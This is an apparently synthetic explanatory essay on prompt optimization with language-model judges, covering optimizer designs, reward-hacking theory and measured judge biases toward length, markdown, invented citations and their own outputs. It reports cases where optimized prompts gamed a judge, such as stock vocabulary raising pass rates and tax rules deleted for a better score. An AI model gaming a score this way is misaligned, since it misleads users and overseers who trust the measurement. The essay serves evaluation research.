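# What prompt optimization selects for when a language model is the judge

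## How a language-model judge selects prompts

Prompt optimization is the automated search for better instructions to give a language model. People who use a model regularly, for example to answer customers or review contracts, write a prompt that goes before every input, and small changes to it can change the answers considerably. Writing the prompt by hand takes trial and error. Optimization software instead drafts new versions, runs them, and keeps the ones that score best.

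Older prompt optimization methods mostly scored prompts by comparing the model's answers with an answer key, but many tasks have no key, and human labels are slow and expensive to collect. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of companies that need a decent prompt to launch a text classifier before any large labeled dataset exists. Many systems now use a second language model to grade the answers, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. It is cheap and works on almost any kind of text, but language-model judges tend to favor longer answers, confident phrasing, certain formats and text from their own model family. A search that keeps the prompts such a judge scores highly might therefore select prompts that lead to better work, or prompts that lead to text with the features the judge favors.

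The *task prompt* is the text that the search tries to improve. The *task model* uses that prompt to answer each input. The *judge* scores or compares the answers, and the *optimizer* proposes new versions of the task prompt. The *judge score* is the number or win rate used to decide which prompts to keep. *Task quality* is how well the answers do what the user wanted, as measured by something other than the judge used in the search.

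### One round of the loop

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt optimization on open-ended questions from Swiss university law exams. The search started from a seed prompt that told the task model to act as an expert in the course, assume Swiss law unless the question said otherwise, and cite provisions down to the paragraph and letter. The task model answered 60 questions four times each, and a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 against a detailed rubric. The optimizer then took the answers that scored below the seed prompt's baseline, wrote a criticism of the prompt that might explain their low scores, and edited the prompt accordingly.

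Each edited prompt then went through a larger trial of 240 other questions, again with four answers per question, for a total of 960 graded answers per prompt. The prompt with the highest mean score became the parent of the next round. The search stopped after six rounds. None of these steps requires a person to read the answers.

The quantity that decides survival is the prompt's fitness:

F(p) = (1/n) Σ J(x, M(p, x)), summed over n inputs x

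Here p is the task prompt, M(p, x) is the text the task model writes for input x under that prompt, and J is the judge's score for that text. The optimizer searches for the p with the highest F. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) define the goal the same way but allow any metric in place of J, including an exact match with a known answer.

The prompt p appears only inside M, so the judge sees the question and the answer but not the instructions that produced the answer. Two prompts that lead the task model to write the same text therefore have the same fitness, even if their wording is very different. An instruction that the task model ignores has no effect on fitness, no matter how good it sounds. If the task model follows an instruction to open with a short overview, the effect on fitness depends on how the judge scores answers that open that way.

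Reading a winning prompt is a poor way to find out why it won. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, analyzed a prompt that their search had selected for a system that writes cited research reports. Nearly half its words were training questions copied with their answers. Yet the prompt improved on the seed prompt by about as much on those questions as on unfamiliar topics (0.090 against 0.079, on a scale from 0 to 1), so the copied answers had not helped. They stayed in the prompt because they were added in the same rewrites as edits that did help.

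Some systems also have a model read the prompt itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which a reviewer model grades the text of each proposed edit before the edit is tested. Edits that pass this review are still kept or rejected based on how they change the answers.

### Ways of asking for a verdict

The simplest judge prompt has the judge read one question and one answer and return a number, such as a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes such a template. The fitness formula applies to these ratings without changes.

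Alternatively, the judge compares the answers that two prompts produce for the same input and picks the better one. A prompt's fitness is then its win rate, the share of inputs on which the judge picks its answer over the other prompt's. Wu and colleagues rank prompts by how many others each one beats more than half the time, so a prompt's rank depends partly on which other prompts are in the pool.

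Researchers disagree about whether judges should compare answers or score each one separately. Wu and colleagues chose comparisons because separate scores are poorly calibrated, so one judge may give a 7 where another gives a 5. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a problem with comparisons. They gave judges pairs of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. Judges that scored each answer separately on a 1–7 scale gave identical scores in 85 to 93% of cases. Judges that compared the two side by side could declare a tie but did so in only 2 to 7%. Both positions can be right, since comparisons may be more consistent between runs and still depend on the wrong features. The reluctance to call a tie seems more worrying for a prompt search, because the prompts that survive to later rounds may well produce answers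 of nearly equal merit, and the judge may then choose between them on something other than merit.

A judge can also work from a rubric, a written list of requirements. In the version that *RubricEval* (2026) describes, the judge checks each requirement separately and a formula combines the results, so mistakes on single items carry through into the total. Lumer and colleagues used a reward of this type, which was zero if the final answer was wrong and otherwise a weighted sum of scores for four things: whether each cited page existed, whether it was about the claim, whether it supported the claim, and whether the citations were numbered properly. Splitting the score up gives the optimizer specific failures to work on, as *Autorubric* (2026) points out. But the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that a judge applying a detailed rubric in one go does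 better than one checking item by item on tasks where completeness matters, because omissions are harder to spot in fragments.

The judge may also get a reference answer. The template in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) instructs the judge to compare the answer with the reference, find and correct mistakes, and then rate the answer from 1 to 10. This helps most with facts the judge may not know. The judge still applies its own standards to anything the reference doesn't settle, including style.

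### ProTeGi, SPO and GEPA

Three optimizers come up again and again in this literature, and they give the judge quite different amounts of influence.

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced ProTeGi in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* for classification tasks such as detecting hate speech. They scored prompts without a judge, using F1, a measure of agreement with human labels that balances false alarms against misses. A model reads small groups of errors and writes a criticism of the prompt, called a "gradient" by analogy with the way neural networks learn. The model then edits the prompt to address the criticism and paraphrases the result to get more candidates. A selection procedure uses a limited number of trials on the most promising candidates and carries four into the next step. Elganayni and colleagues later replaced F1 with a judge's rubric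 score, so a "mistake" became an answer the judge had marked down.

*Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPO, a method that needs no labels. It starts with one prompt and three sample questions. In each iteration, the optimizer reads the current best prompt and the answers it produced, then writes a new prompt. The task model answers the same questions under the new prompt, and the judge compares the two sets of answers four times in random order. The judge sees a short statement of requirements and the answers, marked A and B. If the new answers win, the new prompt replaces the old one. In one published run, on puzzles about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, the judge accepted five of ten rewrites. The prompt grew from two sentences to a paragraph that asked for a defined starting position, a record of every step and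 a summary.

Xiang and colleagues concede that repeated comparisons cannot fully remove the judge's biases, but argue that the biases do not change the overall trend because the verdict is only a reference for the next round. This seems to conflict with their algorithm, in which the verdict alone decides which prompt the next round starts from.

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), from Agrawal and colleagues, keeps a population of prompts. It runs one of them on a few inputs, and a feedback function returns a score and text, such as compiler errors or the rubric items an answer failed. A second model reads the prompt, the record of the run, the score and the feedback, and rewrites the prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same inputs, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set. GEPA keeps prompts that hold the top score on at least one validation input, discards those that another prompt matches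 or beats on every input, and picks the next prompt to rewrite at random, favoring those that lead on more inputs. This keeps the search from settling on one early winner. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

The score in GEPA need not come from a judge. When it does, the judge can influence both the content of new prompts and which ones are kept. Lumer and colleagues, for example, passed their judges' written reasons for the weakest citations to the model that rewrote the prompts. In SPO, the judge only picks the winner.

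### Tuning the judge is a different job

The same software can also rewrite the judge's own prompt, which is easy to confuse with optimizing task prompts. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) used GEPA and four other methods to adjust a judge that rated e-commerce chatbot conversations for bias, toxicity and personalization. People had already rated the same conversations, and the search kept the judge prompts whose scores came closest to the human average. The judge was therefore being tested against human ratings, whereas in task-prompt optimization the judge's scores are the standard. A report that GEPA raised a judge's agreement with people is not evidence that task prompts chosen by that judge improved anything.

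Tuning the judge before optimizing against it is sensible, but it may not be enough. Kleinkop and colleagues describe what they call judge drift, in which an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the cases it judges have changed. A task-prompt optimizer is meant to change those cases. It rewrites the prompt until the answers look different, so the judge's earlier agreement with people is weak evidence of how well it will judge new kinds of answers that nobody has checked.

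### What can happen to quality

Let Q(p) be the same average as F(p), but with a true measure of task quality in place of the judge's score. A successful search raises F but does not necessarily raise Q.

When the judge's score rises, Q may rise, stay the same, or fall. Wahi reports an optimizer that made a compliance-review agent wrap every explanation in stock vocabulary that its judge favored. The agent's pass rate for reasoning rose sharply, but it found defects no more precisely than before. In another of Wahi's loops, Q fell. A data error had marked correct warnings about missing tax clauses as false alarms, and the judge applied those labels faithfully, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt to get a better score. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for a gain in the measured score without the improvement that the score was meant to track.

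Prompt optimization probably often finds a real improvement along with a *judge-pleasing trait*, a feature that raises the score by more than it raises quality. For example, the judge's score might rise by ten points when the improvement in the work justifies only three.

On a multiple-choice exam, counting correct answers is enough to tell these cases apart. This is harder for essays, reports and advice, because readers also want them to be well presented. The sample judge prompt in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) includes the criterion "well-organized and easy to understand," and Wu and colleagues list clarity among the criteria for their open-ended questions, so a judge that gives credit for a clear layout is following instructions. But a judge can give more credit for layout than it is worth to the reader, or reward a well-organized answer that is wrong, and neither problem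 is visible in the score.

In the law exam study, Elganayni and colleagues reviewed the ten questions with the largest score gains and found the new answers more detailed and legally more plausible. The answers produced by prompts from the more lenient judge restated the facts, named the provisions and worked through the analysis much as German-tradition law schools teach. Every improved answer was also longer than the one it replaced. The researchers concluded that the gains came from methodical reasoning rather than surface formatting, and they may be right. But the ten cases were chosen using the judge's own scores, and length, structure and substance all increased together, so the review cannot show how much each contributed to the gains.

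### Checks from outside the loop

A check is independent if its measure was not used to choose the prompt. In practice, this means using known answers, human ratings or a different judge. Many studies also test on held-out inputs, which the optimizer never saw, but this is a weaker safeguard if the same judge scores the outputs.

- Held-out inputs expose memorized cases and lucky picks. Lumer and colleagues chose their best prompt on 24 validation tasks, where it beat the seed by 0.202. On 500 tasks about other topics the gain was 0.079. They traced the gap mainly to picking a winner on a small sample with a noisy judge, since the memorized answers had turned out to be useless. The same judges scored both sets, however, so any fondness they had for a certain style would have raised both numbers.

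- Known answers show whether the task model gets more things right, and no amount of polish can move that count. They exist mostly for closed questions, so a gain there may not carry over to essays. They can also be wrong, as the tax clauses show.

- Human ratings can cover open-ended work. They are expensive, which keeps samples small, and people have a weakness for fluent prose too. It also matters what they rate. One of Lumer's co-authors labeled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judges' decisions, and agreed with the judge of factual support 80% of the time. That is a test of the judge. Whether readers would prefer the optimized reports is another question, which only ratings of the reports themselves could answer.

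- A different judge reveals tastes peculiar to the first one, including *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favor text that it or a close relative wrote. Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 held-out tasks with a model from another company, and the gain held up (0.129, against 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks). Twelve tasks is very few. And if both models like long, well-ordered, confident answers, the second will confirm the first whether or not the work got better.

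## What theory says about selecting on a flawed score

The gap between a prompt's average judge score, F, and its average task quality, Q, is:

G(p) = F(p) − Q(p)

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical companion to the account of the compliance-review agent, defines the gap this way and warns that it only means something when both quantities share a scale. What matters for the search is how two prompts compare:

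F(A) − F(B) = [Q(A) − Q(B)] + [G(A) − G(B)]

The judge picks the better prompt unless the difference in gaps points the other way and is larger than the difference in quality.

A judge's scores can be very inaccurate without changing which prompts the search keeps. If a judge gives every answer one point too many, the error cancels when prompts are compared, so the search keeps the same prompts as it would with a perfect judge. The same is true if the judge is too harsh on question 7, because every prompt has to answer question 7.

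Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a score misspecified when it fails to put outputs in the right order of preference. For prompts, the right order is not enough, because fitness is an average. Suppose the judge orders every answer correctly but scores the best ones too low, so an answer worth 9 gets a 7. Prompt A always produces answers worth 5. Prompt B produces one worth 2 and one worth 9, for an average of 5.5, but the judge's average for B is 4.5, so A wins. The judge can also miss a difference entirely. Wang and colleagues give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score, so the search does not favor the prompt that leads to valid proofs.

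### A judge that likes length

Errors that depend on the content of the answer do not cancel, because a prompt can change the content. In an invented example, a judge adds 0.3 points for every 100 extra words, whatever the words are. Prompt A raises quality by 0.4 points without changing length. Prompt B leaves quality the same but makes the task model pad each answer with 200 empty words. A's score rises by 0.4 and B's by 0.6, so the search keeps B and discards A, even though only A improved the answers.

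If the judge added only 0.15 points per 100 words, B would gain 0.3 points and A would win. The break-even rate is 0.2 points per 100 words, at which B's 200 extra words would cancel A's 0.4-point advantage in quality. More generally, if the judge adds r points per 100 words, w hundred words of padding outscore a real improvement of q points whenever r is greater than q/w.

The 0.2 threshold applies only to this pair of prompts, so a lower rate isn't always safe. At 0.15, a prompt that adds 300 words gains 0.45 and beats A. Real improvements probably get smaller as a search goes on, while an instruction to write more stays just as easy to add, so a bias too weak to change the result in the first round might change it in the fifth.

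The optimizer may also propose a prompt C that makes the real improvement and adds the padding. C gains 1.0 points from the judge, of which 0.4 are real. If the padding does readers no harm, the user loses only an accurate measurement. If every 100 words of padding lowers the answer's value to readers by 0.1 points, C is worth 0.2, half as much as A, and the judge still prefers C. Experiments that pad answers without adding content can measure how large the length bonus is in actual judges.

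### Picking a winner from noisy scores

Selection inflates the winner's score even when the judge has no bias. If a search tries ten equally good prompts on 24 tasks each, and scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, each prompt's average score has a standard deviation of 0.3/√24, or about 0.061. The search picks the prompt with the highest average, which is higher than the others only by luck.

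Smith and Winkler worked out the size of this effect in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reports that the best of ten equal options looks better than it is by 1.54 standard deviations on average, if the errors are independent. The standard deviation here is 0.061, so the average overestimate is about 0.09. Halving it would require four times as many tasks.

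The overstatement is largest when the ten prompts are equally good. With three equal options it is 0.85 standard deviations, but it falls to 0.22 if each option is truly one standard deviation better than the next, because the best one then usually wins on merit. Assuming independent errors is also pessimistic, because all ten prompts face the same 24 tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all ten averages rise together, which favors none of them. If shared luck made up half the variance, the expected overstatement would be about 0.07.

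Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops where models rewrote their own instructions. They scored classification and math problems against known answers, without a judge. When a loop chose instructions on 16 items, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 fresh items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. They found the same problem in the validation scores that GEPA uses to pick its winner. With 16 validation items, those scores implied a gain of 18.8 points at sorting bank customers' queries, but the real gain was 1.2. On math problems, they implied a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was slightly worse than the one it replaced.

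After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39% of proposals in these loops improved on the current version, so many of the apparent improvements on a small test set were rewrites that scored higher by chance. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a change, and none reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher. Scoring the original and current instructions on 64 items that the loop never used for selection removed the average overstatement and took about a tenth of the evaluation budget, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) similarly advises social scientists to choose the prompt on one labeled set and report its performance on another.

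When a judge does the scoring, the measured score is Q plus G plus luck, and scoring new tasks with the same judge removes only the luck. A search could use thousands of tasks and find a gain that repeats in full on new ones, yet still have picked prompt B from the length example.

### When more optimization starts to hurt

Researchers who train language models met this problem before prompt optimizers did. They often train a language model to score well on a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this optimization goes too far. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized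 for the small models' scores while tracking the large model's score.

The large model's score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. One of their methods was best-of-n, which draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, the curve followed a simple formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Gao and colleagues modeled what happens when a reward model picks the best of n samples with the formula R = d(α − βd). R is the true reward, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. True reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000. Larger reward models trained on more data generally reached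 higher true rewards, which is somewhat encouraging for people who use stronger judges.

Ordinary noise cannot produce this decline. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an option with score f is:

E[Q | f] = average Q + (f − average F) × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(error))

When half the variance in scores is error, an option that scores 0.10 above average is expected to be about 0.05 better than average. The share of variance that reflects quality is never negative, so under these assumptions a higher score never means lower expected quality. Selecting for higher scores can lower expected quality only if the error is of another kind. Gao and colleagues discuss features, such as answer length, that accompany good answers without making them good.

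How often the score is wildly wrong also matters. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a score that equals the goal plus an independent error, and examine how the two are related among the top-scoring options. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If errors are normally distributed and the overall correlation is 0.99, the relation stays positive even when the search keeps only about one option in 50 billion. If extreme errors are much more common, as in a power-law distribution, their rule of thumb for the same correlation is to keep at least the top 14% of options. Stricter selection can lower quality. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and find the same type of outcome as long as extreme values of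 both the error and the goal are rare.

A judge that scores from 1 to 10 cannot be wrong by more than nine points, so the worst of these results do not strictly apply. But it can still give full marks to a small class of answers that don't deserve them. Those answers might hardly affect the judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers, and a strong search would tend to find them.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, classify what can happen to true quality in best-of-n as n grows:

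| Regime | Typical cause |
|---|---|
| Steady gain | Quality rises with the score all the way up |
| Gain, then decline | Quality rises with the score at first, but the very top scorers are worse |
| Immediate decline | Higher-scoring answers are worse throughout |
| Decline, then gain | Quality falls with the score at first, but the very top scorers are good |

According to the theorem, the winner's expected quality has at most one turning point as n grows, for any bounded measure of quality. That seems too strong. Suppose quality is high only in two narrow bands, around the 90th percentile of scores and around the 99.99th. With n = 10 the winner usually comes from near the lower band, with n = 300 from between the two, and with n = 10,000 from near the upper one. As n grows, expected quality would therefore rise, fall and rise again. The four regimes are still a sensible guide when quality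 has a single peak or dip along the score scale.

A score that is wrong for only a few answers can still mislead selection. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the score disagree with true quality only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Once n reached about 50, a method that sometimes picks an answer other than the top scorer gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, which always picks the top scorer among n answers. Tuning that method requires a sample of true quality scores, which people who rely on a judge often lack.

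The mathematics of best-of-n, which picks among answers, would also apply to an optimizer that drew n prompts independently and kept the one with the highest score. But ProTeGi, SPO and GEPA build each round on the prompts kept from the last. This changes the pool they draw from, so there may be no single n to adjust.

### Why staying close to the start is not enough

An obvious precaution is to keep the new prompt's behavior close to the old one's. Wahi tests this with a calculation on a made-up model whose five possible outputs are scored by two judges with different defects.

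| Output | Share at the start | True reward | Score, defect A | Score, defect B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Defect A overrates two rare, poor outputs, while defect B overrates a worthless output that the model already gives half the time. The average true reward at the start is 0.31.

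Wahi models a prompt as a single parameter that shifts probability from output a toward output e, or back, up to a fixed limit. Under defect A, the optimizer shifts probability toward e, and true reward rises to 0.60. The good output c goes from 16% of answers to 47%, but the overrated outputs d and e together go from 4% to 39%. The limit helps here. A more flexible optimizer, free to set all five probabilities, reached 0.67 but then fell to 0.40 as it optimized harder.

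Under defect B, the optimizer turns the same dial toward *a*, which grows to 92% of answers. The judge's average score rises from 0.75 to 0.87, while true reward drops from 0.31 to 0.04.

The shift that ruined the model was smaller than the one that helped. I calculated KL divergences of 0.44 and 1.22 from Wahi's numbers. Output a was already common, so the optimizer needed only a small change. Similarly, a task model in a real system might already pad half its answers, and one line in the prompt could make it pad nearly all of them.

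Distance does put some limit on the damage. Wahi derives a bound from a standard inequality:

change in G ≤ M × √(KL/2)

M is the range of the judge's error, from its worst underrating to its worst overrating. Under defect B, M is 0.95, so the gap could grow by at most 0.44, and it grew by 0.39. A much tighter limit on distance would have prevented most of this growth, but the same inequality applies to true reward, so the tighter limit would also keep the search from improving the prompt much.

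Prompt optimizers don't usually limit this kind of distance. They are more likely to limit the number of edits or the length of the prompt, and Wahi points out that limiting text doesn't limit behavior. The five-word instruction "Explain every step in full" might double the length of every answer, while a page of background could change almost nothing. Small edits also add up over many rounds. Gao and colleagues make a related point about training, that a very small but well-aimed change can alter what a model does while the KL divergence stays low.

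*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues on whether an imperfect score can be unhackable, meaning that no change in behavior can raise it while lowering the true reward. When the possible behaviors form a continuous range, the only unhackable scores are useless ones, such as a constant, and ones that rank everything as the true reward does. When there are finitely many behaviors, a useful unhackable score that differs from the true reward exists under mild conditions. Prompts of limited length over a fixed vocabulary are finite in number, so the first theorem does not rule out a useful, unhackable but imperfect judge for prompt search. But there is no reason to expect a language model with a scoring rubric to be one, and a user without access to true quality could not check.

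### How often a search finds the error

All of these models assume that the optimizer can already reach outputs the judge overrates. In the length example, prompt B is already one of the candidates. Wahi's dial reaches the overrated output by construction, and Wahi says the calculation is not evidence of how often or how badly deployed systems go wrong. A real optimizer has to write the sentence that brings out the overrated trait, and theory gives no probability that it will.

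The probability could be high for some traits and close to zero for others. The optimizer is a language model, and language models tend to write instructions such as "be thorough" and "explain your reasoning" when asked to improve a prompt. Those instructions could trigger a judge's preference for length even if the optimizer never searches for weaknesses. The optimizer might never discover an odd preference for one particular phrase unless the judge's written feedback reveals it.

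Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, measured how often searches find errors in a different setting, where a model seeks reward under regulations with known loopholes. Evolving the prompt uncovered 52 to 59% of the loopholes, depending on whether the regulations were historical, synthetic or fictional. Best-of-n uncovered 44 to 61%, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, uncovered 52 to 61%. Prompt search found about as many loopholes as methods with much more freedom. These figures do not transfer directly to judges, and they may be too low for the most common biases, since a preference for long answers is much easier to find by chance than a loophole in a regulation.

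## What judges reward when the content stays the same

A search is more likely to exploit a bias that is common and large, and researchers can measure both properties without running a search. They give a judge two answers with the same content, change one surface trait in one of them, and count how often the judge prefers the changed answer. In a harder test, they add the trait to a wrong answer and leave the correct answer unchanged.

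Some of these biases don't matter for prompt optimization. Many judges have favored whichever answer they read first, but a task prompt can't change the order. The prompt can, however, easily make every answer longer, more confident or full of headings.

### Length

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five judges from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. It used 500 math and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. A separate model padded one of the two with sentences that repeat what the answer already says. For example, one padded answer takes six sentences, including the phrase "interestingly enough", to work out that a pen costs a dollar.

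All five judges chose the better answer less often when it was padded, by 10 to 19 percentage points. Padding the worse answer changed little, because it was already losing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of two older judges also in the comparison, favored padding. It chose the better answer 9 points more often when that answer was padded, and the worse answer 13 points more often when that one was padded.

The researchers count the newer judges' lower scores for padded answers as a bias, since the instructions told the judges to ignore length. But padding makes an answer slower to read, so these judges may be right to mark it down for clarity. In either case, a search that used one of these judges would be unlikely to keep a prompt that makes the task model repeat itself.

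Judges from 2024 and 2025 are less uniform. For *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a model expand answers averaging 64 words to an average of 178 words without adding facts. Judges could pick either version or declare a tie. The bias score is the share of 50 pairs on which the judge picked the longer version, minus the share on which it picked the shorter one, so zero means no preference. Soumik scored the preference for markdown (headings, bullets and bold text) over plain prose the same way, using pairs with identical content.

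| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, Claude's score comes from a margin of six pairs and GPT-4o's from a margin of two, so both could be due to chance. Llama's margin of 22 pairs is much harder to attribute to chance.

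Soumik also cut 25 long answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version was more complete. All five judges chose the complete version 88 to 100% of the time. They can evidently detect missing content, but some also favor longer answers even when the extra length adds no content. An instruction such as "be thorough" probably adds both useful content and padding, so it is hard to tell how much of a higher score reflects better answers.

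The judge's prompt also changed the result. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Adding a rubric and running each comparison in both orders raised the scores to +0.28 and +0.14. A more careful judge prompt may therefore introduce a preference for length.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares judges with human annotators. GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers 11.3 points more than the annotators did, and Llama 3.3 70B favored them 9.9 points more. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favored them about 2 points less than the annotators did. When the annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. This share ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, so a length bias measured in English may not apply to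 a prompt that serves Spanish-speaking customers.

None of these experiments gives the bias in points per 100 words, the unit needed to work out when padding beats a real improvement.

### Tone and claimed authority

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges still pick the right answer when the wrong one is made to look more convincing. In one test, the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions while the right one had no citations. In another, the wrong answer used phrases like "it is definitively established" while the right one hedged. A third test added equations, step headers and labels to the wrong answer, and a fourth made it longer. Each test had 500 questions, and the table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

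| Trait of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | 79% | 71% | 51% |
| Assertive wording | 99% | 92% | 93% |
| Rich formatting | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| Extra length | 94% | 95% | 76% |

Confident wording reduced the judges' accuracy only a little, at least on questions with a definite answer. Invented authority reduced it much more, and Gemma was close to guessing. These figures include the judges' ordinary mistakes as well as the effect of the trait, but a warning about fake authority raised Claude's accuracy from 79% to 91%, so the citations seem to account for at least 12 percentage points of its errors.

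Lukassen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They added an invented book reference, web address or quotation to one of two answers, and all five 2026 judges became less likely to choose that answer. The judges' median accuracy was 67% without citations, 89% when the worse answer had the citation and 31% when the better one did. Some of the inventions were obviously fake, such as a Nelson Mandela quotation about birds leaving the nest. Yin and colleagues' citations were more believable and were part of the argument, which may be why they worked. Neither experiment used real sources, so they don't show how a judge would treat a task prompt that makes the task model cite real ones.

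Emotional tone had the largest effect that Lukassen and colleagues measured. They had a model rewrite answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful while keeping the conclusion. When the better answer was the one rewritten, the 2026 judges' median accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. The cheerful tone did the least harm, but the typical judge still kept its original verdict only 56% of the time. The rewriting may have made the answers less clear, which would justify part of the drop.

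Nobody is likely to optimize a prompt for anger, but a company might want its support assistant to sound warm, and a search using one of these judges could reject the prompt that achieves this. Biases against a trait make the search discard good prompts, and they are harder to notice than biases in favor of one because nobody sees the rejected prompts.

### Formatting

Formatting produced the largest scores in Soumik's experiment. Four of the five judges preferred markdown to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Soumik showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a preference for the first answer cannot explain these scores.

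The preference for markdown depends on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on math and factual questions but had no preference on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing (−0.45). Each figure comes from only ten questions, but the pattern makes sense because headings and lists help a reader follow a calculation more than a story.

In the tests by Yin and colleagues, the same kind of trait rarely led the judge to prefer a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the plain correct answer over a formatted wrong one 98% of the time. The two experiments used different judges, but together they suggest that formatting mostly affects choices between equally good answers and counts for little against a factual error.

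### Whether readers share these tastes

A judge's preference for bold text might match what readers prefer. To test this, Soumik and one other person judged 30 of the markdown pairs. They chose markdown in about 34 of 60 verdicts (57%), which is not clearly different from chance. Four of the model judges chose it in 73 to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o chose it in 53%. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so readers may not care much about markdown.

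*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes a far larger sample of 137,113 votes on 116 models. The votes come from Compar:IA, a French government website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The paper estimates how strongly each formatting feature is associated with winning, after accounting for which models wrote the answers.

Bold text had the strongest association with winning. An answer that led its rival in bold text by one standard deviation of the difference between answers had 19% higher odds of winning, or about a 54% chance in an otherwise even match. The odds were 9% higher with more headings, 7% higher with more lists and 3.5% higher with more emoji, while code blocks made no detectable difference. Answers with more bold text tend to be longer, and when the researchers controlled for length and features of the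 language, the figure for bold fell to 11%. Length itself was associated with 8% higher odds.

These associations come from real votes, and the researchers did not add bold text themselves. People and models may use more bold when they have distinct points to make, and voters may be responding to those points. The association was also weaker in multi-turn conversations, although users choose whether to continue a conversation.

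If task quality means what readers prefer, the judges' preference for formatting is partly correct, since French voters also lean toward bold text and longer answers. But the voters' lean is mild, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.76 is close to the maximum. Formatting is a judge-pleasing trait only to the extent that judges favor it more than readers do, and here that excess looks much larger than the preference they share. If quality means factual accuracy, the votes don't justify the judges' preference, because presentation can sway voters too.

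### Self-preference

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a win rate alone cannot separate this from bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses the problem by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with external "gold" judgments.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program can check. Twelve models wrote code for 177 problems and then judged whether each program would pass each of its tests. For the tests that programs had failed, the researchers measured how much more often a judge wrongly passed its own program than one from an unrelated model.

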